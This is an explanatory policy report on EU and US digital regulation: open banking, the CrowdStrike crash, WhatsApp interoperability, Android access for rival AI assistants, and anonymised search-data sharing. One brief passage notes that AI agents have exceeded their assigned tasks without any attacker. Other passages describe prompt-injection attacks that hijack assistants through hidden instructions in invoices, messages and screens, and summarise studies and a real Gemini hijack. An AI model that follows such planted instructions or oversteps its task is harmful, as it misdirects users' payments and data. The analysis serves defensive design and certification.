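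The bureau sent its new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026 without publishing it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* cites a law firm's report that banks might be allowed to charge for data requests after a set number of free ones. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

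Banks have to pay for a secure interface, so some charge is defensible. But a fee per request costs the most for services that check accounts often, and a bank that competes with them has a reason to set it high. If the CFPB allows fees, it should tie them to the cost of providing access. Otherwise a bank could use high fees to keep out a competitor that it can no longer exclude on security grounds.

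Open banking supports a design rule that the company holding the account should check the customer's identity and give each third party its own limited permission, which the customer can withdraw. The company should repeat the check only as often as the risk justifies. Open banking also shows that third parties need a guarantee of how well the interface works, since the bank has little reason of its own to keep it fast.

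### Windows security software and the kernel

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Part of CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. An ordinary app that fails usually just closes, but a failure in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

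CrowdStrike found that one check in its software was designed to use 21 pieces of information but received only 20. The update made the software look for the missing one, so it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

Microsoft told the Wall Street Journal that it could not legally close off Windows the way Apple closes off its own system. It cited a 2009 understanding with the European Commission that required it to give security companies the same access to Windows that it had. If Microsoft were right, the crash would be among the strongest evidence that an openness mandate can damage security.

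The commitment Microsoft published in December 2009 requires less than that. Microsoft promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products use and make them available to competing products. This guarantees equal access but sets no minimum for how deep the access must go. Competitors' security software could run in the kernel because parts of Microsoft's own, Defender, ran there. Microsoft could have moved competitors' software out of the kernel if it had moved Defender out too.

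Apple had already shown that this was feasible. In 2019 it introduced an interface that let security products monitor a Mac from outside the kernel, and it began phasing out most third-party kernel software. After the crash, the Commission said that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to new threats within competition law, and that the company had never raised a security concern about the arrangement.

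Microsoft has a better argument than the one it made, which is that it had good reason to expect a dispute if it closed the Windows kernel. When it restricted changes to the kernel in some versions of Windows Vista in 2006, the security companies Symantec and McAfee complained, and Microsoft agreed under pressure from the Commission to build new interfaces for them. The 2009 promise also made closing the kernel more expensive, because Microsoft would have had to rebuild its own product as well. The promise may therefore help explain why the kernel was still open in 2024, but it did not require Microsoft to keep it open.

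It also did not require CrowdStrike to send an inadequately tested file to all its customers at once. A gradual release would have prevented most of the damage, even with the software still in the kernel. Microsoft had tested and signed CrowdStrike's kernel program, but its approval did not cover the faulty file, which was data that the program read later. That gap matters for any scheme that certifies software, including AI assistants, whose behaviour can change without an app update.

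Microsoft has since started to build the alternative. It met security companies in September 2024 and announced in June 2025 that some of them, including CrowdStrike, would get a private preview of a Windows platform for running security products outside the kernel. It also required its partners to test updates and release them in stages, and added a tool that can repair computers remotely when they fail to start.

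The Slovak security company ESET insisted in 2024 that kernel access should remain an option. Software outside the kernel may detect less of what an attacker does, and an attacker who gets into the kernel can switch that software off. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, warned that users would not be safer if only Microsoft could offer effective protection. His concern would be justified if Microsoft's Defender kept privileges that its competitors lost. Regulators can check for that by comparing what Defender and its competitors can detect and block under the new system.

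A platform owner should give outsiders access to the same functions as its own product, through an interface that keeps one product's failure from bringing down the whole system. It should also use that interface itself. Otherwise, it has little incentive to fix the interface's weaknesses, and its competitors have good reason to suspect that the security argument is a pretext.

### How WhatsApp connects to other services

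Messaging looked like a harder problem, because many security experts doubted that separate services could connect without weakening end-to-end encryption, which keeps the keys on users' devices. If one company had to decrypt messages and encrypt them again for the other's system, it could read them.

Article 7 of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to let other messaging services connect free of charge if they ask. Both sides must preserve the level of security, including end-to-end encryption, that the gatekeeper offers its own users. The duty first covered text messages, pictures and files sent between two people. It extended to groups two years after the Commission designated the service, and will extend to voice and video calls four years after designation, which for Meta's WhatsApp is September 2027.

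Meta published its technical terms in March 2024. It asks other services to use the Signal protocol, which WhatsApp uses for encryption, or to show that their own method is equally secure. The other service's app encrypts each message on the sender's device and passes it to WhatsApp's servers, which deliver it to the recipient still encrypted. The other service has to vouch for its users' identities. It also stores encrypted copies of photos and other files, which the WhatsApp user's phone retrieves through a Meta server.

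Meta requires other services to connect to WhatsApp's servers on its terms, though it could have let them build their own software to imitate those servers. The requirement lets Meta limit spam and block abusive accounts. It also lets Meta see which WhatsApp users talk to people on the other service, and when, even though encryption hides what they write.

Few services have joined. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, both far smaller than WhatsApp. Users in Europe have to switch the feature on before they can receive messages from either. Signal and the Swiss messenger Threema, two of the best-known private messaging services, had already declined. Signal objects to lowering its privacy standards, which are stricter than WhatsApp's about data other than the messages themselves. The encryption requirement is not the obstacle, because Signal invented the protocol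 that Meta asks for.

Article 7 has so far protected encryption but done little for competition. Security conditions are probably only part of the reason. People who want to reach someone on WhatsApp can install it for free, and a small company has to build and maintain a connection to it for users who may never turn it on. Whether a regulator judged this a success or a failure would depend on whether it counted only breaches or only new competitors.

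The case still supports a useful rule, that the protection should be published as a condition others can test and enforced by users' devices. The gatekeeper then does not have to trust the companies in between with the contents of messages, though it still has to trust the app at the other end. If a careless app stores received messages in readable form, WhatsApp's encryption cannot protect the sender.

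### When the outside company provides an AI assistant

Suppose a plumber emails an invoice for €480 and the customer asks an AI assistant to pay it. A criminal has broken into the plumber's email and added hidden instructions for the assistant to use a different account number.

If the assistant connects through open banking, the bank sees a licensed company with valid permission asking for an ordinary transfer, and nothing in the request shows that the instruction came from a criminal. The customer may notice a strange payee when the bank asks for approval. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number, which would catch a criminal who changed only the number.

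These checks work because a payment has a few fixed parts that a bank can compare and a person can read. They are far less useful if the customer tells the assistant, "Sort out my overdue bills." The assistant has to decide which emails are bills, which ones are overdue and whom to pay. The customer could approve each payment, but people who have to approve everything tend to stop reading the requests or stop using the service, like the budgeting customers who gave up after 90 days.

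Two provisions in the new payments regulation could reduce the number of approvals. Customers can authorise a series of payments to a company once, if they agree in advance how often and how much it may charge. They can also set spending limits, and an increase requested online takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. An assistant could have a weekly limit of €500 and a list of approved payees. Hidden text could still make the assistant waste money, but only up to €500 a week and only on approved payees.

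Some assistants may avoid the dedicated interface. An assistant built into a browser can open the bank's website and click through it with the customer's login. This is close to screen scraping, and the bank likewise may not know who is acting. The regulation's ban is aimed at account information and payment services, so its effect is less clear if the assistant runs on the customer's own computer. As in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the question is whether the user or the assistant's provider is gaining access. In the United States, the CFPB's decision about who counts as a consumer's representative could affect the answer for bank data.

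Keeping software out of the kernel would not stop the false payment either, because the assistant in this example does its damage through functions it is supposed to have. Even a perfectly contained assistant that can send email can send the wrong email. The restriction is still worth having because it prevents an assistant from crashing the phone or reading another app's memory.

Encryption has a different weakness here. If the plumber sends the invoice over WhatsApp, encryption stops anyone from altering it on the way, but it doesn't remove text that was hidden in the invoice before it was sent. The assistant also has to read the decrypted message. If it does this on its provider's servers, the provider can read a message that even WhatsApp can't, and the plumber never agreed to that. An assistant that runs entirely on the phone avoids this, but today's phones can run only smaller models,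 which may be easier to fool.

In all three cases, the protection depends on knowing beforehand what a legitimate request looks like. Designers can preserve some of this protection by separating the assistant's ability to interpret requests from its ability to act on them. For example, an assistant without permission to pay could read the invoice and pass only a name, an amount and an account number to a second program, which can pay but never sees the email. The bank could then compare those details with the customer's earlier payments to the plumber. This works for paying a known supplier, but replying to the plumber's email is much harder to protect, because there is no short list of things an email may say, and a single sentence can give away a door code.

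## Deciding which AI assistants may control a phone

An AI assistant installed on an Android phone can answer questions but do little inside other apps, because Google reserves most of the tools for acting in those apps for its own assistant, Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share 11 Android features with other companies. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. People generally carry only one phone, as Bruegel points out, so a company that cannot serve them on that phone can hardly serve them at all.

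The order is a specification decision under Article 6(7) of the DMA. The Commission opened the case in January 2026 and published draft measures in April. According to Digital Policy Alert, Google asked the EU's General Court in September to annul the decision. The decision's first deadline is still 1 February 2027.

### What the 11 features do

The European Commission groups the features by what an assistant needs: a way for the user to start it (invocation), information about what the user is doing (context), the ability to act, and computing resources.

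| Group | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Start when the user says its own phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Centralised app data | Search data from many apps in one place on the phone | Yes |
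| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate another app by imitating a user | Yes |
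| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or screen brightness | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use the AI models that come with Android | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

A phone has to listen constantly, even in standby, to detect a wake word such as "Hey Google", so the duty applies only to devices that already have a chip that can do this. Google must eventually let several assistants listen at once, each for its own wake word.

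Centralised app data is kept in a shared store on the phone, which an assistant can search instead of searching each app separately. The assistant finds only what the app's developer and the user have chosen to share. Context-aware intelligence combines what is on the screen with signals such as location, so the assistant can, for example, suggest a restaurant while two friends are chatting about dinner.

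An assistant can act inside another app in two ways. With structured integration, the app offers a list of tasks and the assistant requests one. Google must make Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone available this way. With screen automation, which needs no such list, the assistant opens the app in a separate virtual window, reads the screen, and taps and types as a person would. In describing screen automation, the Commission mentions the user's consent but not the app developer's. An assistant might therefore operate a shop's app even if the shop offers it no tasks, much as Perplexity's did on Amazon's website.

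Models that run on the phone can summarise a text or recognise speech without sending anything to a server. Assistants will get the same access as Google's own services to Android's built-in models, including the small Gemini Nano models.

Google must provide all this for free, as effectively as it does for its own services, and on other manufacturers' Android phones too. It may not reserve a feature for the user's default assistant. When it adds something to one of the 11 features for its own use, it must offer the addition to others at the same time.

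Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features rather than 11. The April draft listed 13, although an earlier Wolters Kluwer commentary found only nine in it. The final list drops "proactive suggestions" and "integration with first-party services" as separate items, but Wolters Kluwer treats the second as surviving under a new name. The Commission's list now puts access to Google's own apps under structured integration. This move matters more than the count because it means that Google may require certification before a rival's assistant can use Gmail or Calendar through structured integration.

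The final measures also leave Google more technical freedom. For wake words, the draft would have required Google to create or open a particular programming interface, while the final text specifies only what developers must be able to do. This lets Google's engineers choose a safer design. It also makes it harder for a competitor to prove that its access is worse than Gemini's, because there may be no documented interface to compare.

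### Where the Commission drew the line

Six features are open to any outside app, whether or not it uses AI. Google may set privacy, security and integrity conditions for the other five, most of which let an assistant search across apps or act in them. The Commission calls allowing such conditions an exceptional measure that reflects how sensitive these five features are.

Google wanted to restrict the other six as well. According to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026), the Commission declined, reasoning that rivals need only the access Google's own services have, but Google may ask again.

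The line between features that can require certification and those that can't is easy to defend for the home button and the on-device models, but harder to defend for ambient data. Context-aware intelligence can require certification partly because it draws on the screen and the phone's sensors, yet ambient data provides live input from the screen and the microphone without certification. A company that failed certification might be able to use ambient data and background execution to build a cruder version of context-aware intelligence. Its assistant could not tap "send", but the company could still learn a great deal about the user.

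Users still have to consent, but Bologa notes that a user may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation yet be unable to judge whether its maker will keep the recording secure.

### Taking an assistant through certification

Suppose a 12-person company in Porto makes an assistant called Tandem, which rearranges appointments for hairdressers, plumbers and other self-employed people. Without certification, Tandem could have its own wake word, follow what is on the screen and run in the background. It would need restricted features to search a plumber's messages in the central store, or to move an appointment and tell the client.

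Google must publish draft terms for its certification programme by 1 February 2027, and the company in Porto may comment on them. The final terms are due by 1 May, when Google must also start accepting applications. The company can apply to Google or to an independent certifier.

Wolters Kluwer quotes some of the conditions that the Commission's measures allow. Tandem would need "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it work out what a user wants and act on it. It would have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection. Its maker would have to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for testing how well Tandem resists them. Google sets the detailed criteria, which must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. It may not add commercial conditions, such as a share of Tandem's revenue,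 and Google's own services must meet the same eligibility conditions.

The reasoning requirement is odd if the aim is safety, because a simple program that can only move appointments is easier to check than one that can attempt anything. Services that do not use AI can apply through a separate process, which Google should not be able to make slower.

If Tandem applied on 3 May 2027, it would be due an answer by 31 May, because an assessment may take at most four weeks. Even with a certificate, it would have to wait for Android 18, the next major release, in which Google must provide the features by 1 August 2027. The only feature Google may delay until Android 19, due by 1 August 2028, is letting several assistants listen for wake words at the same time.

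If Tandem was refused certification, the company could appeal to a body that Google appoints. Meanwhile, users could still exempt Tandem from certification on their own phones, which keeps Google from having the final say over what people run on devices they own. But few hairdressers will look for this option, so the company would probably still lose most of its market after a refusal.

Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant, but only if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause users severe and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that the measures let Google decide what counts as such evidence, and that Play Protect, Google's existing tool for disabling harmful Android apps, has a record of false alarms. The wording also suits a dishonest company better than an honest one whose assistant criminals have just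 learned to hijack, even though an hour's delay could matter most in the second case. Google should be able to act at once in both cases, provided that someone independent reviews the suspension within days.

A certificate also may not cover later changes, as happened with Microsoft's approval of CrowdStrike's software. If Tandem relies on a model that runs on a server, its maker could replace the model the day after the assessment without changing the app on anyone's phone. The terms should specify which changes require a new test.

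### How often attackers succeed

Several research teams measured prompt injection against phone assistants in 2026. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps on simulated phones. The user's request was always harmless, but the researchers hid a malicious instruction in something the agent would come across while carrying it out, such as an email, a product page or a calendar entry. Software checked whether the harm had occurred, for instance whether an email had gone to the attacker's address, and a language model judged the unclear cases.

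Depending on the agent, at least part of the attack was carried out in 40.4% to 66.9% of the tasks in which the agent reached the hidden instruction. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 87 of 130 tasks. The lowest rate came from a small model that failed to reach the instruction in 53 of its 142 tasks, so its score is hard to compare with the others. A certifier would need to check how often an assistant gets stuck, since one that often does can look safe.

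In a further experiment, the team added an instruction to distrust content found in apps and tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, one of the original six models, and Gemini 3 Flash, a new addition. Attack success fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the models became safer largely by failing to complete the user's tasks. The number of tasks in which the model resisted the attack but did not do what the user wanted rose from 2 to 20 for Qwen3.5 and from 5 to 19 for Gemini 3 Flash.

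Malicious text fooled the agents least often when it arrived in structured replies from other software, while malicious emails and text messages worked well against the general-purpose models. This is a reason to steer assistants towards structured integration where an app offers it, though Chen and colleagues did not test Android's own version of such integration.

In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited phone screenshots so that an ordinary-looking review, comment or message contained a lure, then asked five models what to do next. Across 1,111 altered screenshots from ten apps, the models took the attacker's action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. The rate averaged 43% for Amazon's app and 20% for TikTok. The realism of the fake text barely affected whether it worked, so filtering out odd-looking text would not help much. Most of the models were small, and each chose a single action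 rather than completing a whole task.

Some agents read the accessibility tree, a description of the screen that Android provides for aids such as screen readers. The tree can include text that the user cannot see. *Not an A11y* (2026) tested two tools that let AI models control Android phones in this way. With one of them, MobileRun, attacks succeeded 82.2% of the time when it used Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 and 54.4% when it used Qwen3.6. Such tools already exist without the access the Commission has ordered, so denying rivals official access would not remove the danger. It might push some developers towards less secure methods, as banks' resistance once prolonged the use of screen scraping.

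*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports far lower rates from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and about 3% (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are not comparable with those from the phone studies, because the competition counted every failed experiment as an attempt and participants had to make the agent do harm without leaving any sign of it in its final answer.

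Even a 0.5% success rate is a concern when messages are free to send. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 200 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers also learn from their failures.

These studies mostly tested models without the protections that companies add to finished products, and developers have since replaced many of the models. But finished products have failed too. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach hijacked Gemini on Android through ordinary message notifications, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* (2026). An attacker could have controlled smart home devices or started a video call. SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google in August 2025, and Google fixed it in mid-November. The Hacker News (2026)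 reports that Google had already strengthened Gemini after SafeBreach's earlier attack through calendar invitations. There is no evidence that anyone used the newer technique outside the research.

Agents can also exceed their assigned tasks without an attacker's involvement, and AI developers and government testers disclosed cases of this in 2026. Some of the cases came from tests with deliberately weakened safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often a phone assistant would do this, but certifiers have reason to check for it.

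### Google's objections and its critics

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two heads of Android security at Google, argue in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that the decision undermines Android's security model. They welcome certification for the five restricted features but want it to be stricter and to cover more.

They object most strongly to letting users bypass certification, calling such loopholes "a gift to scammers". A caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud department could talk a frightened customer into installing an "assistant", exempting it from certification and letting it operate other apps. A customer who is following the caller's instructions will press "allow" at every prompt. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the decision's safeguards can withstand such scams. A waiting period, like the one for raising spending limits in the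 EU's new payments regulation, would help because these scams depend on urgency.

Google also complains that any unvetted app could get "continuous, hidden background access" to microphones and screens. It is doubtful that this access would be hidden, because the Commission applies the same conditions for user consent and awareness to other companies' apps as to Google's. If Gemini has to show that it is listening, Tandem will have to as well. But the rest of the complaint has merit, because a malicious app can get consent by lying about what it does.

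The argument about independent certifiers is weaker. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that apps could get restricted access through a certifier without any oversight by Google or the device makers. But according to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates. Google wants the final decision on every approval, suspension and revocation. That would reduce outside certifiers to advisers and leave rivals dependent on Google.

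Google's point about standards is better. ETSI, a European standards body, published its first baseline security standard for AI in December 2025, but according to Google it does not yet cover the risks specific to agents. A certifier therefore has no accepted test to apply. But the same gap affects Gemini, which already works on these phones.

Twelve people from security and consulting firms signed Google's post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, such as DEKRA, Applus+ and SGS, which might earn money from a larger certification programme. DEKRA argues that the Cyber Resilience Act aims to minimise a device's exposure while the DMA opens the device up. These aims are in tension but compatible, since a manufacturer can offer a powerful function and still limit who can access it and what it can do.

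Apple (2026) had made similar objections to the April draft, including that wake words could cause accidental recordings. Apple has a stake in the outcome. In Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber sees no reason why the Commission would not demand much the same of the iPhone.

Gruber calls the order a "recipe for disaster" and says that Google is not allowed to apply any checks to rival assistants, which is wrong for the five restricted features. He thinks Google will probably build all the required features and no major assistant will use them, because they will exist only on Android and only in the EU. He notes that Apple had to allow other companies' browser engines on the iPhone in the EU, and nobody has shipped one. If he is right, the decision will create little danger or competition.

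George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, regards the security campaign largely as lobbying. According to Bologa, he argues that established companies have a commercial interest in making openness look dangerous. She agrees that regulators should test such claims but adds that a fair test must be able to confirm a security objection as well as reject it. The evidence on prompt injection supports her because it shows that assistants are easy to hijack, so the objection has merit even though Google profits from it.

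### What the Commission had refused Apple

In its March 2025 decision on iPhone features, the Commission read Article 6(7) as protecting only integrity and held that distrust does not justify refusing access. It added that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Sixteen months later, it let Google set conditions on privacy and security as well as integrity, including conditions on how a developer runs its business.

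In her commentary for Wolters Kluwer, the competition scholar Alba Ribera Martínez calls this a blatant contradiction. She points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly those a rival assistant needs most. Software can check whether an app holds a certain permission, but people must judge what counts as "adequately hardened", which is slower and less consistent and gives Google room to favour itself. She suspects the Commission changed course because it thinks AI agents are riskier than connected devices. When she wrote in July 2026, the Commission had published its measures but not its full reasoning.

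She is right that Google has discretion, but it is more limited than Apple's would have been if the Commission had accepted distrust as a reason to refuse access. Google must decide within four weeks, must judge its own services by the same conditions and does not control the only route to a certificate. These limits will do little good if the conditions are vague. A company can easily produce a written policy on AI vulnerabilities, but a certifier can learn almost nothing from it about whether a hidden line in an invitation can take over the company's assistant.

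### Why the feature should decide, and not the phone

The risks of AI agents justify a check that the Commission refused for watches. When a watch displays an iPhone's notifications, the main danger is that its maker misuses them, and the law can hold that company responsible. An assistant can harm its user even if its maker is honest and the user has agreed to everything, because a stranger can take control of it by planting a sentence in something it reads. A fine under the GDPR would come long after the assistant had sent the plumber's client list to a criminal. An outsider can measure an assistant's resistance to such attacks, unlike a company's general trustworthiness, and this answers the Commission's main objection to Apple's argument.

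The integrity exception can also cover prompt injection, at least in part, because a criminal who operates someone's apps through a hijacked assistant is doing something close to the unauthorised access that integrity measures are meant to prevent. Conditions on how Tandem's maker uses calendar data are harder to justify under that exception and belong under Article 8(1) and the GDPR.

Android and the iPhone should be treated alike, because letting software that reads strangers' messages act on them is equally dangerous on either phone. If the Commission later orders Apple to open screen automation to rival assistants, Apple should be able to require certification on the same terms as Google. Google should not require a certificate for a watch that only displays messages, since the watch doesn't act on them.

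The two decisions could treat the same security risk differently. Under the Apple decision, another company's watch can receive an iPhone's notifications and send replies without a certificate. If the watch's maker added an AI agent that answered messages by itself, a malicious message could hijack that agent too. An Android assistant that did the same through structured integration might need certification.

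Certification is easiest to justify if it consists mainly of tests. For an assistant that rearranges meetings, Bologa suggests sending it a malicious invitation, checking whether it can transfer data to a service the user has not approved, and withdrawing its permission to read the calendar halfway through. The results should show which safeguards worked, but only certifiers and the Commission should receive the sensitive details. She would apply the same tests to Google's own assistant wherever it has comparable abilities.

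Certifiers would also need new attacks, because developers can train an assistant to resist the ones they already know. Gray Swan's competition could supply some. It ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with British and American government institutes as partners, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection.

Google's terms will also need a pass mark for resisting attacks. Since Article 6(7) is about equal access, the obvious requirement is that rivals do at least as well as Gemini. The terms should also set a minimum for every assistant with restricted access, and Gemini should lose that access if it falls short. Google's models had the highest failure rates both in the study by Chen and colleagues and in Gray Swan's competition. Those results are for older models without Gemini's full protections, so the current product may do much better.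 If it does not, requiring rivals only to match Gemini would admit nearly all of them without making anyone safer.

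## Sharing search data without identifying users

On 16 July 2026, the same day it opened Android to rival assistants, the European Commission decided how Google must share search data under Article 6(11) of the DMA. The article requires Google to share search records and to anonymise the personal data in them. These requirements are in tension because unusual searches are the most useful to a competitor and also the most likely to reveal who made them.

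### The dataset almost nobody bought

Google first offered a dataset in March 2024. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. A second rule withheld or merged the figures for results that fewer than five signed-in users had seen. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, which summarises the Commission's reasoning, reports that these rules removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and 30% to 40% of query volume.

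Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Anonymizing Search* (2026) puts the losses from anonymization at more than 99% of unique queries and 42% of search volume. The percentages differ because the first counts each different text once, while the second counts every search. "Weather" is one unique query even if millions of people type it.

A small search engine can already answer common searches such as "weather", but it needs Google's records for the unusual ones it rarely receives. About 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new, as Desfontaines notes in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, and over 13 months, 80–90% of the different queries each come from only one user.

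The data was also 4.5 months old on average, and a full quarterly file for Europe cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Google did not let AI chatbot providers apply. In two years it found one licensee, which bought only a small sample.

Desfontaines, a privacy engineer, calls the data "all but useless" for improving a search engine. The Commission paid him to advise it on the case, and before that he led Google's anonymisation consulting team.

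### Four steps before a record leaves Google

Google's first dataset contained totals. It now has to share individual records, each with a query, the results shown, their positions on the page, and what the user clicked on and for how long. New records must come out daily, at least seven days after the search. Each goes through four steps:

1. **Remove identifiers.** Google deletes account names, IP addresses, device numbers and the exact time, keeping only the day. It also deletes the web addresses of advertisements, though competitors can still see that an advertisement appeared and how users reacted to it.
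2. **Suppress rare terms and long queries.** Software picks out names, street addresses, phone numbers and similar details, then splits the remaining text into words. Google drops the record unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for every one of these items in the past 13 months. It also drops queries longer than 95% of the unique queries in the same language. For English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
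3. **Generalise the metadata.** Google replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people, and the device with "desktop", "mobile" or "tablet". At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language that day. If they don't, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record.
4. **Link up to three queries.** Google may connect one user's successive searches if the user clicked on a suggestion such as "Did you mean", or typed a new query that contains the previous one.

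The first step protects privacy the most because it breaks up search histories. In 2006 AOL published search logs that replaced each user's name with a number. Journalists identified one woman by combining her searches for a local landscaper, a surname and a housing development, none of which would have been enough alone. Exact times are risky for a similar reason. Researchers re-identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix ratings by matching its dates to public reviews on another website, as Alba Ribera Martínez recalls in Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*.

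The fourth step restores some of the lost value. Desfontaines gives the example of a user who searches for "grand prix" and then "grand prix attack". This pair shows that some people who type the first phrase want a chess opening. Since the second query contains the first, the pair reveals hardly more about the user than the second query would alone.

The shared data becomes more useful mainly because the new rule checks the parts of a query separately. Few people will type "best climbing gym Vienna 2026", so Google's old rule would probably have removed it. The new rule keeps it because "climbing", "gym" and "Vienna" are all common. PPC Land reports that the rare-term rule removes between 10% and 20% of unique queries.

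In May 2026 Google proposed, as a compromise, replacing each rare query with the closest one that 30 people had typed. The Commission objected that small changes in wording can alter the meaning. For example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. The Commission also calculated that fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original text over 13 months.

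### What k-anonymity protects

The third step uses k-anonymity, a property of a dataset in which every record shares its listed attributes with at least k people or records. Suppose four people in the south-west of Ireland each make one search in English, on a phone, on the same day:

| Town | Region | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Cork | South-West | weather tomorrow |
| Cork | South-West | cheap flights to malaga |
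| Tralee | South-West | pizza open now |
| Dingle | South-West | can dingle school fire pregnant music teacher |

If Google released the towns, the records would form a group of two for Cork and groups of one for Tralee and Dingle. The value of k is the size of the smallest group, so k would be 1. Anyone who knew which person in Tralee had searched that day could read that person's query.

If Google releases only the region, all four records look alike apart from the query, and k rises to 4. Someone trying to pick out the Tralee user's record from the metadata has a one in four chance. With 1,000 users in the group, the chance is 0.1%. The European Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, where the chance is about 0.003%.

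But this calculation covers only region, device and language. The Dingle query is as revealing in a group of 29,000 as in a group of four, because its own words point to one teacher at one school. The second step would probably not remove it either, since all its words are common and it is only 45 characters long. Ribera Martínez likewise criticises the final rules because a query made entirely of common words can still be unique. To make the text itself k-anonymous, Google would have to require that many people had typed the same query, the rule that emptied its first dataset.

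Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* replies that a query may be unique because language is varied, which doesn't reveal who typed it. The climbing gym query fits this argument perfectly, but the Dingle query fits it less well. The teacher, her sister, the head of the school or a curious parent might have typed it, and nothing in the record would show which of them did. A neighbour who saw it would still guess, and might well be right. Uniqueness is therefore a poor test of risk, but some unique queries should worry Google and the Commission, and the rules have no step for finding them by their meaning.

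### Contracts, audits and a closed environment

The Commission accepts that the technical steps leave some risk, so it also relies on rules about who may have the data and what they may do with it.

An applicant must run a search service in the EU. AI chatbots that search the web qualify. The service must have averaged at least 50,000 EU users a month over the previous year. The applicant must also have operated in the EU for at least two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies under EU sanctions and companies controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. Data that leaves the European Economic Area must keep equivalent protection.

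Successful applicants must keep the records in an environment separate from their other systems, where nobody can combine them with other data, and delete them after 13 months. They may not pass the records on, use them for advertising or try to identify anyone, and even a failed attempt to identify someone is a breach. A chatbot company may use the data to improve how its product finds web pages, but not to train the general-purpose model that writes the answers. If it trains a search model on the data, it must test before release whether the model repeats records from it.

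An independent auditor has to approve these arrangements before the company receives any data. The company must pass another audit within six months and one every year after that. According to Desfontaines, a company caught breaking the rules would lose the data and the money it had invested in using it, so it has a strong reason to comply. The price should deter fewer applicants than before, because Google may generally charge only the extra cost of sharing plus a capped return.

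Ribera Martínez criticises two of the entry conditions. The financial thresholds may shut out a technically excellent newcomer with little capital, and Google has to judge whether a foreign state controls an applicant, which governments normally do using intelligence that Google lacks. The Commission concedes that some genuine newcomers will miss the thresholds, but suggests they may get better results from larger search engines that receive the data.

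Google objects that neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect someone who re-identified users in breach of contract. This is partly right. Access logs can show an auditor that an employee copied a million records, but not that the employee read one query and recognised a neighbour. Contracts work best against companies, which have something to lose, and against large-scale re-identification. They do little to deter a curious employee and do not bind someone who steals the data.

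### How the draft changed

The Commission published its first version on 16 April 2026 and consulted on it for about two weeks. The final version is considerably stricter:

| Measure | Draft, April 2026 | Final decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group sharing region, device and language | 50 signed-in users | 1,000 signed-in users |
| Location | Map cells of at least 3 square kilometres | Regions of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people |
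| Queries linked to each other | No maximum | Three |
| Measurements of the user's screen | Included | Removed |
| Separate processing environment | Not required | Required |
| Delay before sharing | Near real time | At least seven days |

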